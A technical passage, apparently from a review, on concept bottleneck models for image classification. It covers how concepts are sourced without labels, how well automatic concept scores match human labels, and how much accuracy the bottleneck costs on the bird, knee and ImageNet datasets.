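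Other recent models let the number of concepts vary from image to image. *Clarity* (2026) trains a model to select a small set of concepts for each example. *AnyBottle* (2026) puts the concepts in a fixed order. Guided by a black-box model, it builds the list by repeatedly adding the concept that best explains the model's current failures. During training it randomly cuts the list short, so that the model learns to predict from any number of concepts at the top. It can then stop early on an easy image and use more concepts for a hard one, so people get shorter explanations for easy images.

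### Reasons that begin with "not"

A negative weight multiplied by a negative score gives a positive contribution, so the weak presence of a concept can count towards a class. Oikarinen and colleagues label such contributions "NOT" followed by the concept. In one of their examples, "a red head" contributes most to the answer "red-headed woodpecker", and the lack of "a rosy breast" also contributes.

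Some of these reasons are sensible. If two species differ only in whether they have a crest, a missing crest is good evidence for the one without it. But every photograph lacks thousands of things, and a reader learns little about the bird from a list of them. Srivastava and colleagues found that, on the bird dataset, negative reasons made up 23.1% of the five largest contributions in the label-free model and 0.56% in VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from the output of an object detector. Making the label-free model sparser didn't solve the problem. For one bird, at an NEC of 5, four of its five reasons were negative, including "NOT a brown and white color scheme" and "NOT a black and white color scheme".

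The label can also mislead when the scores are standardised, because a negative score then means only that the concept fits less well than usual. If most birds in the training set have dark wingtips, a bird with faintly dark wingtips may get the reason "NOT dark wingtips".

### Concepts that overlap

Weights are most reliable as a measure of each concept's importance when concepts vary independently, which they rarely do. If "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" have the same score in every training image, a read-out that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0 produces the same answers on those images as one with 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4. A reader would conclude from the first that only the breast matters, from the second that only the belly does, and from the third that both do. If a user corrected the breast score alone, the class score would also change by a different amount in each read-out.

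The L1 term is the same in all three cases, because the absolute values add up to 0.8. The squared term, half the sum of squares, is 0.32 for the two lopsided solutions and 0.16 for the even split, so the elastic net favours the even split. Wong and colleagues count it as an advantage of the elastic net over a pure L1 penalty that strongly correlated features tend to enter the regularisation path together. But with α at 0.99, the squared term has a weight of only 0.01, and when concepts are merely similar, small differences in the training data could outweigh it. A strict limit of five concepts also leaves little room to keep both members of a pair.

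Sometimes the overlap is built into the design. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that estimates pain in sheep from the state of the face, with concepts such as "ear flat", "ear rotated" and "eye open". The scores for the possible states of each region add up to 1, so the data determine the weights only up to a constant for each region. For example, adding 1 to every ear weight and subtracting 1 from every eye weight would not change any prediction. The weight of "ear flat" is therefore informative only relative to the weights of the other ear states.

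### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a linear read-out, raising a concept's score by one unit changes the class score by the same amount, whatever the other concepts' scores are. Experts often reason differently, using rules such as "A and B but not C", where A matters only if B is present and C is absent.

If the concepts are all 0 or 1, a weighted sum can still reproduce this rule. With weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1.5, the score is positive only when A and B are present and C is absent. With graded scores, the sum no longer follows the rule, because an A score of 2 makes the total positive even if B is missing. The list of contributions also doesn't show the rule, since it presents A and B as separate reasons that each count on their own.

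A linear read-out can't represent some other relations even when every concept is a perfect 0 or 1. For example, suppose the males of one species have both a red crown and a black back and the females have neither, while in a second species some birds have only the crown and the rest have only the back. To separate the two species, the margin (the first species' score minus the second's) would have to be positive for "both" and "neither" and negative for "crown only" and "back only". But the margin is itself a weighted sum of the concepts, so its values for the first pair must add up to the same total as its values for the second, and no choice of weights can meet both requirements. Adding a concept such as "crown and back match" would solve the problem, but someone has to think of that concept first.

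A small neural network, like the three-layer one Koh and colleagues used for the knees, can learn such relations when it replaces the linear read-out. Its accuracy also tends to improve more when a person corrects the concepts. But each concept's effect now depends on all the other scores, so no fixed weight describes it, and the answer no longer splits into an exact list of contributions.

### Trees and hierarchical bottlenecks

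A decision tree can combine concepts while keeping the reasoning readable. It checks one concept at a time, and each result determines the next check, so "A and B but not C" is a path with three checks. Each path from the top to a class can be written as a rule. But a wrong concept score near the top sends the image down the wrong branch, whereas in a linear read-out the other concepts can outweigh a wrong score. Soft trees reduce this risk by following every branch with some probability, but this makes the explanation longer. Wang and Paschke (2026) point out in *Concept Flow Models* that in one earlier soft tree, every node received the full list of concepts and every leaf contributed to the prediction.

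Their own design puts a small concept bottleneck at each branching point. To build the tree, they average CLIP's image vectors for each class and repeatedly merge the groups that lie closest together. A language model names the groups and proposes concepts, and an L1-penalised classifier selects a few concepts for each node. At node v, the model computes the concept scores a_v for that node alone and turns them into probabilities for the branches:

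p(branch) = softmax(a_v W_v / T_v)

T_v is a learned number that controls how close the node's branch probabilities are to 0 or 1. The score for a class is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it, multiplied by a learned correction for that class. In one example from the bird dataset, the model gives a probability of 100% to the branch for songbirds, 98.99% to the branch for colourful perching birds, and 99.97% to "painted bunting", which multiply to 98.96%.

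Each node is still linear in its own concepts, but the tree's structure determines where a concept can affect the prediction. For a photograph of a cat, the first node uses "facial markings" and "fur texture" to separate animals from vehicles, and later nodes use whiskers and ears to separate cats from other animals. A flat model that Wang and Paschke used for comparison also activated "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for the same cat. The steps can also show where a prediction is uncertain. For one misclassified image, the second branch had a probability of only 69%, against 31% for the alternative.

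On CIFAR-10, with 60 concepts in total, the tree used about 7 concepts per class and flat models used about 57, at nearly the same accuracy. When Wang and Paschke added a sparsity penalty and compared the tree with a flat model at an NEC of 5, the tree was 90.7% accurate and the flat model 85.9%. But on the 200 bird species, without the penalty, the tree still used 109 concepts per class, which is less than a third of what a flat model used but still too many to read easily.

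Random concepts help the tree less than they help a flat model, but with enough of them the tree still classifies well. With 64 random phrases as concepts, a flat model reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the tree reached 76%. With 512, the flat model reached 93% and the tree 90%. The tree needs more random phrases because it divides its concepts among its nodes.

The same division lowers accuracy when the concepts are good, because for a fixed number of concepts, a deeper tree leaves fewer for each node, and errors build up along the path. The hierarchy is also fixed before training, which suits birds and household objects better than classes that belong to several overlapping groups. A readable path may still contain odd reasons. For a picture of a weightlifter doing a "clean and jerk", the model reached the right answer, but its first branch relied partly on "standing musician posture"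 and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the cleaning tool concept came from the word "clean" in the name of the lift.

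## Where do the concepts come from when nobody has labelled them?

Training a concept layer on human labels requires someone to choose the concepts and then label every training image for each one. For the bird dataset, online workers answered about 3.7 million yes-or-no questions. The same procedure would take more than 4.5 billion answers for the 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues. At the price Kumar and colleagues paid in 2009, just under four cents per agreed label, this would cost about $180 million.

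Several methods avoid most of this work by using existing models. They differ in what proposes the concepts, what scores them on the training images, and what the engineer still has to train.

### Concept directions in a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, cut the labelling down without removing it. They take a finished backbone, freeze it and add a concept layer afterwards. A person chooses a concept such as "stripes" and collects 50 images that show stripes and 50 that don't. These images can come from a different dataset than the one the model will classify. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their feature vectors, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept's vector c_i. This is the concept activation vector described earlier, now used as part of the model. For an image with features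 f(x), the concept's score is

score_i(x) = ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖²

The score for a concept is the dot product of the features and the concept vector c_i, divided by the squared length of c_i. It differs from cosine similarity only in the denominator. With features (3, 1) and a concept vector (2, 0), the score is 6/4, or 1.5. The only other part to train is a sparse linear read-out. One such model judges whether a skin lesion is malignant from eight concepts that dermatologists use, with example images for those concepts taken from a separate collection. On the bird data, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to perform about as well.

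If there are no example images, CLIP's text encoder can turn the word "stripes" into a vector, which serves as c_i. This requires no concept labels, but the backbone has to be CLIP's image encoder, because the word's vector is only comparable with CLIP's image features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the concepts for this version from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts that links "cat" to "whiskers" and "truck" to "bumper". They consider this version less suitable for specialised fields because they found CLIP less reliable for concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

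ConceptNet covers cats and trucks but has little on the groove-billed ani, one of the 200 bird species the model had to tell apart. When Oikarinen and colleagues built a bird model on concepts from ConceptNet, it named the right species 2% of the time. With a list of concepts written by a language model, the same method was right 74% of the time.

### A language model writes the list

The label-free concept bottleneck model takes its concepts from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and uses CLIP to score them. The engineer then trains a concept layer and a read-out on top of any frozen backbone.

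The researchers show GPT-3 two worked examples of the format, then ask it to list the most important features for recognising something as, for example, a "red-headed woodpecker". For most other datasets, they also ask for things commonly seen around the class and for broader categories it belongs to. They run each prompt twice and pool the answers for all classes.

The raw list is noisy, so it then goes through five filters. Suppose it contains "a red head", a real concept from the finished bird model, and the five invented phrases in the table.

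| Filter | It removes a phrase if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "large white patches on the black wings" |
| Class names | its similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | "a woodpecker with a red head" |
| Duplicates | its similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9 | "a bright red head" |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores average less than 0.26 | "a snow-covered nest" |
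| Fit | the trained unit matches CLIP's scores by less than 0.45 | "a stiff tail" |

The similarities are between the phrases' text vectors. The first four filters run before training and the last one runs after it. The filters reduced 177 phrases to 142 on CIFAR-10 and removed more than half of about 9,000 on ImageNet.

The filters hardly affect accuracy, but they make the explanations more useful. The three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car" without the filters, and the largest were on four wheels and a steering wheel with them.

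### Fitting the units to CLIP's scores

CLIP now scores every remaining phrase on every training photograph. For concept j, this gives a list P_j with one number per photograph. The concept layer is a matrix W_c that multiplies the backbone's features, and its unit for concept j gives a second list, q_j. Training adjusts W_c until the two lists rise and fall together. It rescales each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written P̄_j and q̄_j, and minimises the cosine-cubed loss:

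L(W_c) = −Σ_j (q̄_j³ · P̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖P̄_j³‖)

The cube applies to each entry separately, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of the two cubed lists. It equals 1 if the unit orders and spaces the photographs exactly as CLIP does. Cubing gives the most weight to photographs that fit the concept unusually well. A photograph that scores 3 standard deviations above average on both the unit and CLIP adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the numerator, while one that scores 1 standard deviation above average on both adds 1. Without the cube, the two would add 9 and 1. For "a red head", the similarity therefore depends mainly on whether the unit gives high scores to the same few dozen striking red heads as CLIP does.

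Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on an ImageNet classifier's output units, whose true meanings are the class names. They used each similarity function to match units with names. Cosine-cubed matched an average of 63% of the units correctly across four sets of test images, while the plain cosine matched 10%. An older function matched 77%, but it isn't differentiable, so it can't be used for training.

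Backbones other than CLIP also work. For the birds, it was a ResNet-18 that already classified the 200 species. After the last filter, the elastic net fits the sparse read-out to the species labels. The whole process takes from a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics card.

The last filter in this procedure compares the unit with CLIP, not with a person's judgement, so it can't catch CLIP's own mistakes. If CLIP scores "a red head" by the species rather than the head, the unit learns the same mistake and passes the filter.

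The list also depends on chance. When the researchers generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy was almost the same, but the new model's explanations for the same photographs used partly different concepts. An explanation from one of these models might therefore have been different in another run.

This approach is easy to reuse. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied it to chest x-rays. GPT-4o wrote the list of concepts, and a version of CLIP trained on medical images scored each x-ray against them. The researchers then split each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. For medicine, however, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using experts' labels where they exist, because their method works best in domains where CLIP performs well.

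### Choosing from hundreds of sentences

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, put their effort into choosing the concepts. Their system, LaBo, uses GPT-3 to write 500 sentences about each class. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a text search deletes the class names. From the candidates S_y for class y, LaBo picks a set C_y, by default of 50 phrases, that makes this sum as large as possible:

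F(C_y) = α Σ_{c in C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{s in S_y} max_{c in C_y} φ(s, c)

D(c) measures how well phrase c discriminates between classes. LaBo averages CLIP's score for the phrase over each class's training images, then divides each average by the sum of the averages to get shares p that add up to 1. D(c) is Σ p ln p. With three classes, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.64, while equal shares give −1.10, so a phrase that fits one class far better than the others scores higher.

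The other term measures coverage. φ is the cosine similarity between two phrases, so each candidate s is covered to the extent that some chosen phrase resembles it. Without this term, the 50 phrases for the woodpecker could all describe its red head. LaBo builds the set greedily, always adding the phrase that raises F most. Each addition raises F less as the set grows, and for functions with this property the greedy result is provably within a constant factor of the best possible.

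CLIP's scores are the direct input to the read-out, which is the only part that needs training. The read-out starts with higher weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class, which helps when there are few training images.

Selecting phrases carefully mattered mainly when training data were scarce. With one training image per class, the phrases LaBo selected gave an average accuracy of 63.0% over 11 datasets, compared with 59.2% for randomly chosen phrases. With all the training images, the averages were 85.7% and 85.1%.

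Yang and colleagues also had crowd workers judge the five highest-weighted concepts of 20 classes in each dataset. On average, the workers thought that a concept described 24% of the images of its own class, but only 14% of the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for that concept. The latter figure was 22.5% for randomly chosen phrases, so the selection had favoured phrases that CLIP matches to images less accurately. Low-resolution images explain some of these poor results, but the content of some phrases was also a problem. One of the three top concepts for the arctic tern was that it "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and one for the Barberton daisy was a misspelt scientific name that belongs to the dandelion.

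### Looking for the concept with a detector

A phrase can match a photograph even when the thing it describes isn't visible. To address this, VLG-CBM (Srivastava et al.) still has a language model propose the concepts but uses Grounding DINO to score them. This object detector takes a phrase and draws a box, with a confidence value, around anything in the image that matches it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes training in which a concept counts as present if the detector returns a good enough box, and as absent otherwise. The concept layer trains on these yes-or-no labels with the cross-entropy loss, as it would on human labels, and a sparse read-out follows. The training images can also include cut-outs of the boxes. A unit trained on the woodpecker's head without the forest behind it has less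 opportunity to learn the forest instead. A person can also check a box at a glance, which is impossible with a cosine of 0.27.

A detector can only find things that occupy a region of the image, so it misses context and relations between objects, as Tapli and colleagues note. It also doesn't reliably reject things that aren't in the image. Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" in the concept list for VLG-CBM's original bird model. Presumably the detector had drawn boxes for both.

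### Discovering first, naming afterwards

All the lists so far begin with words, and the backbone may not represent what the words describe. Discover-then-name models, which appeared in 2024, start from the backbone. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features, a network that learns to reconstruct each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to represent something that recurs in many images. The method then names each direction with the word from a large vocabulary whose text vector is closest to it. A linear read-out learns to classify images from the strengths of the directions.

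The discovered concepts don't depend on a particular set of classes, so they can serve several datasets. But users have no say in the vocabulary, so a radiologist who wants a unit for bone spurs can't ask for one. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) add in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that the closest word to a concept may be too general. Every direction also has a closest word, even if no word describes it.

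DCBM, from 2025, takes its concepts from regions of the training images rather than from words. Segmentation and detection models cut out these regions. The user sees patches of striped plumage, for example, instead of the phrase "striped chest". The method needs relatively little data, but the user has to work out what the patches have in common.

Newer systems combine discovery with stronger language models. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), models that handle both images and text summarise and score the concepts found in the backbone's features. The system then rebuilds each image's feature vector from selected concepts and trains the read-out on the rebuilt vector. *AnyBottle* can also start from the directions of a sparse autoencoder. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods, which suggests that some of the concepts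 in their long lists were unnecessary.

### Captions instead of a list

Cagliyan and colleagues use no concept list until the model has finished training. They prompt Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to write five captions for each photograph, describing visible attributes such as colour, shape and pattern. A filter replaces species names and group names such as "woodpecker" with a neutral term. A text classifier then learns to predict the species from the captions alone, and the model averages its predictions for the five captions. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) explains that earlier systems of this type lost information when they turned images into words. This one still does, though captions have become much better.

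The concepts come from the trained classifier. For each correct prediction, the method deletes one phrase at a time from the caption and measures how far the score of the correct class falls. It then groups similar phrases and ranks the groups by their total effect. The resulting phrases influenced the classifier's predictions, which isn't guaranteed for the phrases GPT-3 lists.

Cagliyan and colleagues compared the lists for the birds by having GPT-3.5 judge whether each concept is associated with its class. It accepted 92% of the caption-based concepts, 86% of VLG-CBM's, and 46% of those from HybridCBM, which learns some of its concepts as vectors and translates them into text. This is a weak test of visual quality, since "a loud caw" is associated with crows but can't be seen.

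A more practical test used VLG-CBM's training procedure for both lists, with five concepts per class on average. Replacing the original concepts with the caption-based ones raised accuracy on the birds from 75.8% to 76.3%, and the gains on two other datasets were no larger. The caption-based list is therefore about as useful for classification as one from a language model that has never seen the images. Even if the names are removed from the captions, the captioning model may still have recognised the species and described what such a bird usually looks like.

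### How well do automatic labels match human ones?

Debole and colleagues made the best direct comparison. They used datasets with human concept labels and gave every method the same human-chosen list, which separates the quality of the scoring from the quality of the list. The datasets were CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities and 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses"; Shapes3d, which has computer-generated scenes of simple objects and 42 concepts such as "red wall"; and the birds dataset, which has 112 concepts. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, gave a yes or no for each concept. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that match the human labels, and recall is the share of human "present" labels that the model finds.

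| Labels from | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model is best on every dataset. The low figures for Shapes3d are surprising, because any of these models should recognise a red wall. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the models' training images.

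The high figures for the birds call for some caution because the prompt for LLaVA included the name of the class, so the model could answer from what it had learned about the species. Since Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same labels, a model that gave the standard description of each species would do well on this test without using the photograph.

The researchers then trained complete models on the automatic labels. On the birds, the label-free model predicted species almost as well as a model trained with human concept labels, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69. Its concept score was far worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.91 for the model with human labels. VLG-CBM scored 0.79 on concepts and 0.60 on species. On Shapes3d, where the task was to spot a red pill-shaped object, the label-free model had an F1 score of 0.96 but a concept score of only 0.31. The paper describes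 the concept score as the area under the ROC curve, but random guessing would give 0.5 on that scale, so a score of 0.25 is hard to interpret. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the exact values.

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reported a similar result earlier. CLIP's scores for the 312 bird attributes had a concept accuracy of 24%, although a classifier built on those scores named the right species 76% of the time. Concept accuracy was 49% on easier concepts, such as those describing the 50 kinds of animal.

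Oikarinen and colleagues got a better result for their ImageNet model when they asked people directly. For each of the 4,505 units, three crowd workers saw the ten highest-scoring photographs and rated how well the concept's name described them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for units of an ordinary network with automatically generated names. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from. They gave lower ratings, averaging 3.66 for the ImageNet model and 3.30 for the ordinary network. But the ten highest-scoring photographs out of many thousands are the easiest cases, so a unit can pass this test and still be wrong about the ordinary photographs for which a user would read its score.

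### Concepts that no photograph can show

Even perfect scoring would not help if the concept list is poor. Debole and colleagues checked the original bird lists after filtering. The label-free list still included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a loud, high-pitched song", and LaBo's included a phrase about being named after the painter Grandma Moses. Such a concept does more harm than an unused entry would, because CLIP's score for "a loud, high-pitched song" varies from photograph to photograph and a unit can learn to match it, probably by picking up the look of small songbirds. The read-out may then give that unit a large weight, leading the user to believe, wrongly, that the model recognised the bird by its song.

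Redundant concepts are less misleading but make the explanations longer. Cagliyan and colleagues found that the label-free model often listed several variants of the same few cues, which the duplicate filter had not removed.

Tapli and colleagues tried to detect a poor concept list before training. For each photograph, they took the 100 highest concept scores, converted them into probabilities p with softmax and calculated the entropy, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 fit equally well. They compared relevant concepts with words from an article on Roman law and with random strings of letters.

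The test worked well with SAIL, a recent vision-language model. On 100 ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, which most label-free methods use, the entropy was almost the same for GPT-3's concepts (4.479) and Roman law (4.480). On the birds, CLIP's entropy was slightly lower, and therefore better, for Roman law (4.42) than for the human-chosen attributes (4.46). The paper describes the separation as consistent across models, but its CLIP figures contradict this.

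They also mixed bird attributes with random words, which made up a quarter of the list, and removed concepts one by one to lower the entropy. Random words accounted for 17.9% of the removals, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Both figures are oddly below the 25% expected by chance. Most of the removed concepts were real attributes in both cases, so for now the entropy can't replace reading the list.

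Reading through a list of concepts takes less work than labelling every image. Crowd ratings of all 4,505 ImageNet units cost about $676, at five cents per rating, and deleting "a Mohs hardness of 10" from a list of concepts for birds takes no expertise. Wrong concept scores are harder to find, because someone has to compare them with the images. Bogani and colleagues found signs that inaccurate concept detection reduces people's trust in a model. Debole and colleagues suggest collecting human labels only for the concepts that the automatic labels get wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images per concept. At that rate, a hundred weak concepts would need 10,000 labels, less than a tenth of what Kumar and colleagues collected in a month.

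## How much accuracy does the bottleneck cost?

A bottleneck lowers accuracy when the concept list leaves out something the answer depends on. If two bird species share all 112 listed attributes and differ only in leg length, a model with perfect concept scores still has to guess between them, while a black-box model can learn the difference from the photographs. Accuracy also falls when the concept scores are wrong or the read-out is too simple for the task.

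But concept labels are also extra supervision, which can raise accuracy. A severity grade gives the network one number per x-ray to learn from. Training it on the radiologists' ten findings as well teaches it which features of the knee matter. Without them, it would need more images to learn this.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared their three training schemes with a black-box model of the same architecture and with a multitask model, which learns from the same concept labels but doesn't have to base its answer on its concept predictions. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the knee grade, which runs from 0 to 3, and the share of bird photographs assigned to the wrong species.

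| Model | Knees | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Multitask, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential models had about 5% less error than the black box, a larger difference than the variation between training runs. On the bird task, every bottleneck model was less accurate than the black box, by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other two schemes.

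The multitask model helps to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the bottleneck. On the knees it did about as well as the best bottleneck models, so the gain there probably came from the labels. On the birds the labels lowered the error from 0.175 to 0.162. The best bottleneck model had an error of 0.199, nearly 4 points higher than the multitask model, which had the same information.

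The extra labels also reduced the number of images needed. A sequential knee model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the black box trained on all of it. The total number of labels was still nearly three times as high, because each image had eleven labels instead of one. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new case may require an invasive procedure and a doctor already reading the scan can record a few more findings with little effort. On the birds, the joint model was only slightly better than the black box, and only when training data were scarce.

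### Birds on the wrong background

A black-box model can learn to recognise a species by its usual surroundings. To test whether concepts reduce this reliance on background, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with one randomly chosen type of place for each species. They shuffled the pairing in the test images, so a cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop.

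The black box got 62.7% of the test images wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share each concept. Black wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds in the training images, so no single background predicts them well.

The bottleneck gave only partial protection, and the models still misclassified almost half of the images. Their concept error was about 7%, roughly twice the error on ordinary photographs. In the training images, the background identifies the species, and the species determines all 112 concept labels, so a concept layer can still learn to use the background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

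### A formula for the gain

Koh and colleagues also derived how much a bottleneck can help in a simple case. The input is d normally distributed numbers, each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. They compared a linear regression from inputs directly to target with an independently trained bottleneck, which fits one regression from inputs to concepts and another from concepts to target.

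Excess error is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible value. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two models' excess errors satisfies

(excess error with bottleneck) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d)·s_Y + s_C) / (s_Y + s_C)

where s_Y is the variance of the noise in the target and s_C the variance of the noise in the concepts.

With 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, k/d is 0.01. If the target is noisy and the concepts are clean, with s_Y = 1 and s_C = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the direct model's excess error. If the target is clean and the concepts are noisy, with s_Y = 0.1 and s_C = 1, the bound is (0.001 + 1)/1.1 = 0.91, which guarantees almost no advantage. The bottleneck estimates only 10 weights from the targets, compared with 1,000 for the direct model, and learns the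 rest from the concept labels, which helps if those labels are cleaner than the targets.

The bound never exceeds 1 as long as there are no more concepts than inputs, so in this setting a bottleneck can't do worse in the long run. This follows from assuming that the target depends on the input only through the listed concepts. The formula therefore includes the benefit of extra labels but not the accuracy lost when a concept is missing.

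### How far the bird attributes go

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested whether the 112 attributes contain nearly everything needed to tell the bird species apart, as the small loss of accuracy would suggest. They trained classifiers to name the species from only the original labels, which describe each photograph separately. The best one, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time.

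This accuracy is far below the 70% to 80% that bottleneck models usually reach. It isn't a strict upper limit, because one non-expert labelled each photograph and an image model can detect finer differences than yes-or-no labels can record. But on this dataset much of a bottleneck model's accuracy seems to come from information other than the attributes a person would see in the picture.

Some of the species accuracy comes from letting each concept score draw on the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept layers with different backbones, then fitted a linear read-out to the concept scores. Species accuracy was 72% with a ResNet-50, which can use the whole image for every concept. It fell to 43% with a backbone that scores each concept from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 32% and 16% with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. Part of this drop is due to lost detail, because smaller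 patches also made the concept scores less accurate, from 95.8% with the ResNet-50 to 90.4% with the largest patches and 76.2% with the smallest. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A small gap between a bottleneck model and a black box on the birds is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are sufficient.

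### Automatic concepts at equal sparsity

De Santis and colleagues made the most recent comparison of models with automatic concepts at equal sparsity. They measure sparsity as the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the summed absolute contributions to a class score, averaged over images and classes. The table shows accuracy at an average of 5 concepts and the mean accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30.

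| Model | Birds, 5 concepts | Birds, 5 to 30 | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | | 76.2% | |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 72.3% | | |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Discover-then-name | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |

M-CBM, their own model, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the black box's features. GPT-4.1 names each direction the autoencoder finds by looking at example images, then labels up to about 1,000 images for it, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels. With five concepts per decision, M-CBM was 3 points less accurate than the black box on the birds and 4 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gap was larger on photographs of skin lesions, where M-CBM scored 72.8% and the black box 79.4%.

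The ranking makes sense, because concepts that the backbone already represents should be easier to predict than concepts a language model guessed. The discover-then-name models also start from a backbone's features, but they work only with CLIP, whereas the other models in the table use a backbone trained on the task. Their low scores may therefore be due more to CLIP's features than to the method.

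Some of the remaining gap arises because the concept model has a sparse last layer, while the black box in the table has a dense one. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) also compares its model with a black box that has a sparse last layer. The concept model was more accurate than this black box on ImageNet and two other datasets, and about as accurate on the bird dataset.

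### Why published accuracies are hard to compare

Oikarinen and colleagues reported 74.3% accuracy on birds for their label-free model, with 25 to 35 weights per class. When Srivastava and colleagues limited the model to five weights per class, its accuracy was 53.5% with a backbone trained on birds and 31.4% with a CLIP backbone.

The choice of backbone can matter more than the bottleneck. On 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues got 91.3% accuracy from a linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-50, and 90.1% from the best concept model they built on the same features. With Perception Encoder, a newer vision network, the linear classifier reached 96.6% and the concept model 96.1%. The concept model on the new backbone was almost 5 points more accurate than the black box on the old one. Similarly, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 84.4%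 on the birds for a concept model built on DINOv2, another recent vision network, and compares this with 74.3% for the label-free model, which used an older backbone.

The useful figure is the accuracy gap between a concept model and a black box on the same backbone, at a stated number of concepts. The ImageNet accuracies that Cagliyan and colleagues list for HybridCBM (83.7%) and M-CBM (72.2%) aren't directly comparable, because HybridCBM uses a vision transformer, a more powerful type of backbone, and nobody matched the two models for sparsity.

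That gap also depends on the model that scores the concepts. When Tapli and colleagues used SAIL instead of the best-performing vision-language model, the concept model on ResNet-50 features reached 85.6%, almost 6 points below the black box.

They also narrow the gap by distillation, which trains the read-out both to predict the right class and to imitate the class scores of a linear classifier without a concept layer. In a separate test with SAIL, distillation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on the ImageNet classes and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, a scene dataset on which the black box reaches 47.3%. The method adds no unnamed units, but the researchers acknowledge that someone still has to check whether it leads the model to store class information in the concept scores.

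### How random concepts can score well

A small example shows how a linear model can reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts. Suppose a backbone gives two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best class score is 3z₁ − z₂. An engineer picks two words from a text on Roman law as concepts, and their scores happen to be

"jurisprudence" = z₁ + z₂

"record" = z₁ − z₂

A read-out with a weight of 1 on "jurisprudence" and 2 on "record" gives (z₁ + z₂) + 2(z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ − z₂, which is the desired score. Other weights would reproduce any other weighted sum of the two features, regardless of what the two words mean.

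The same holds for larger models if they have at least as many independent concepts as features, where independent means that no concept is a weighted sum of the others. If the small model had only the concept "jurisprudence", it would lose the difference between z₁ and z₂. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on 2,048 features, so with a dense read-out its concept names might not limit what it could compute.

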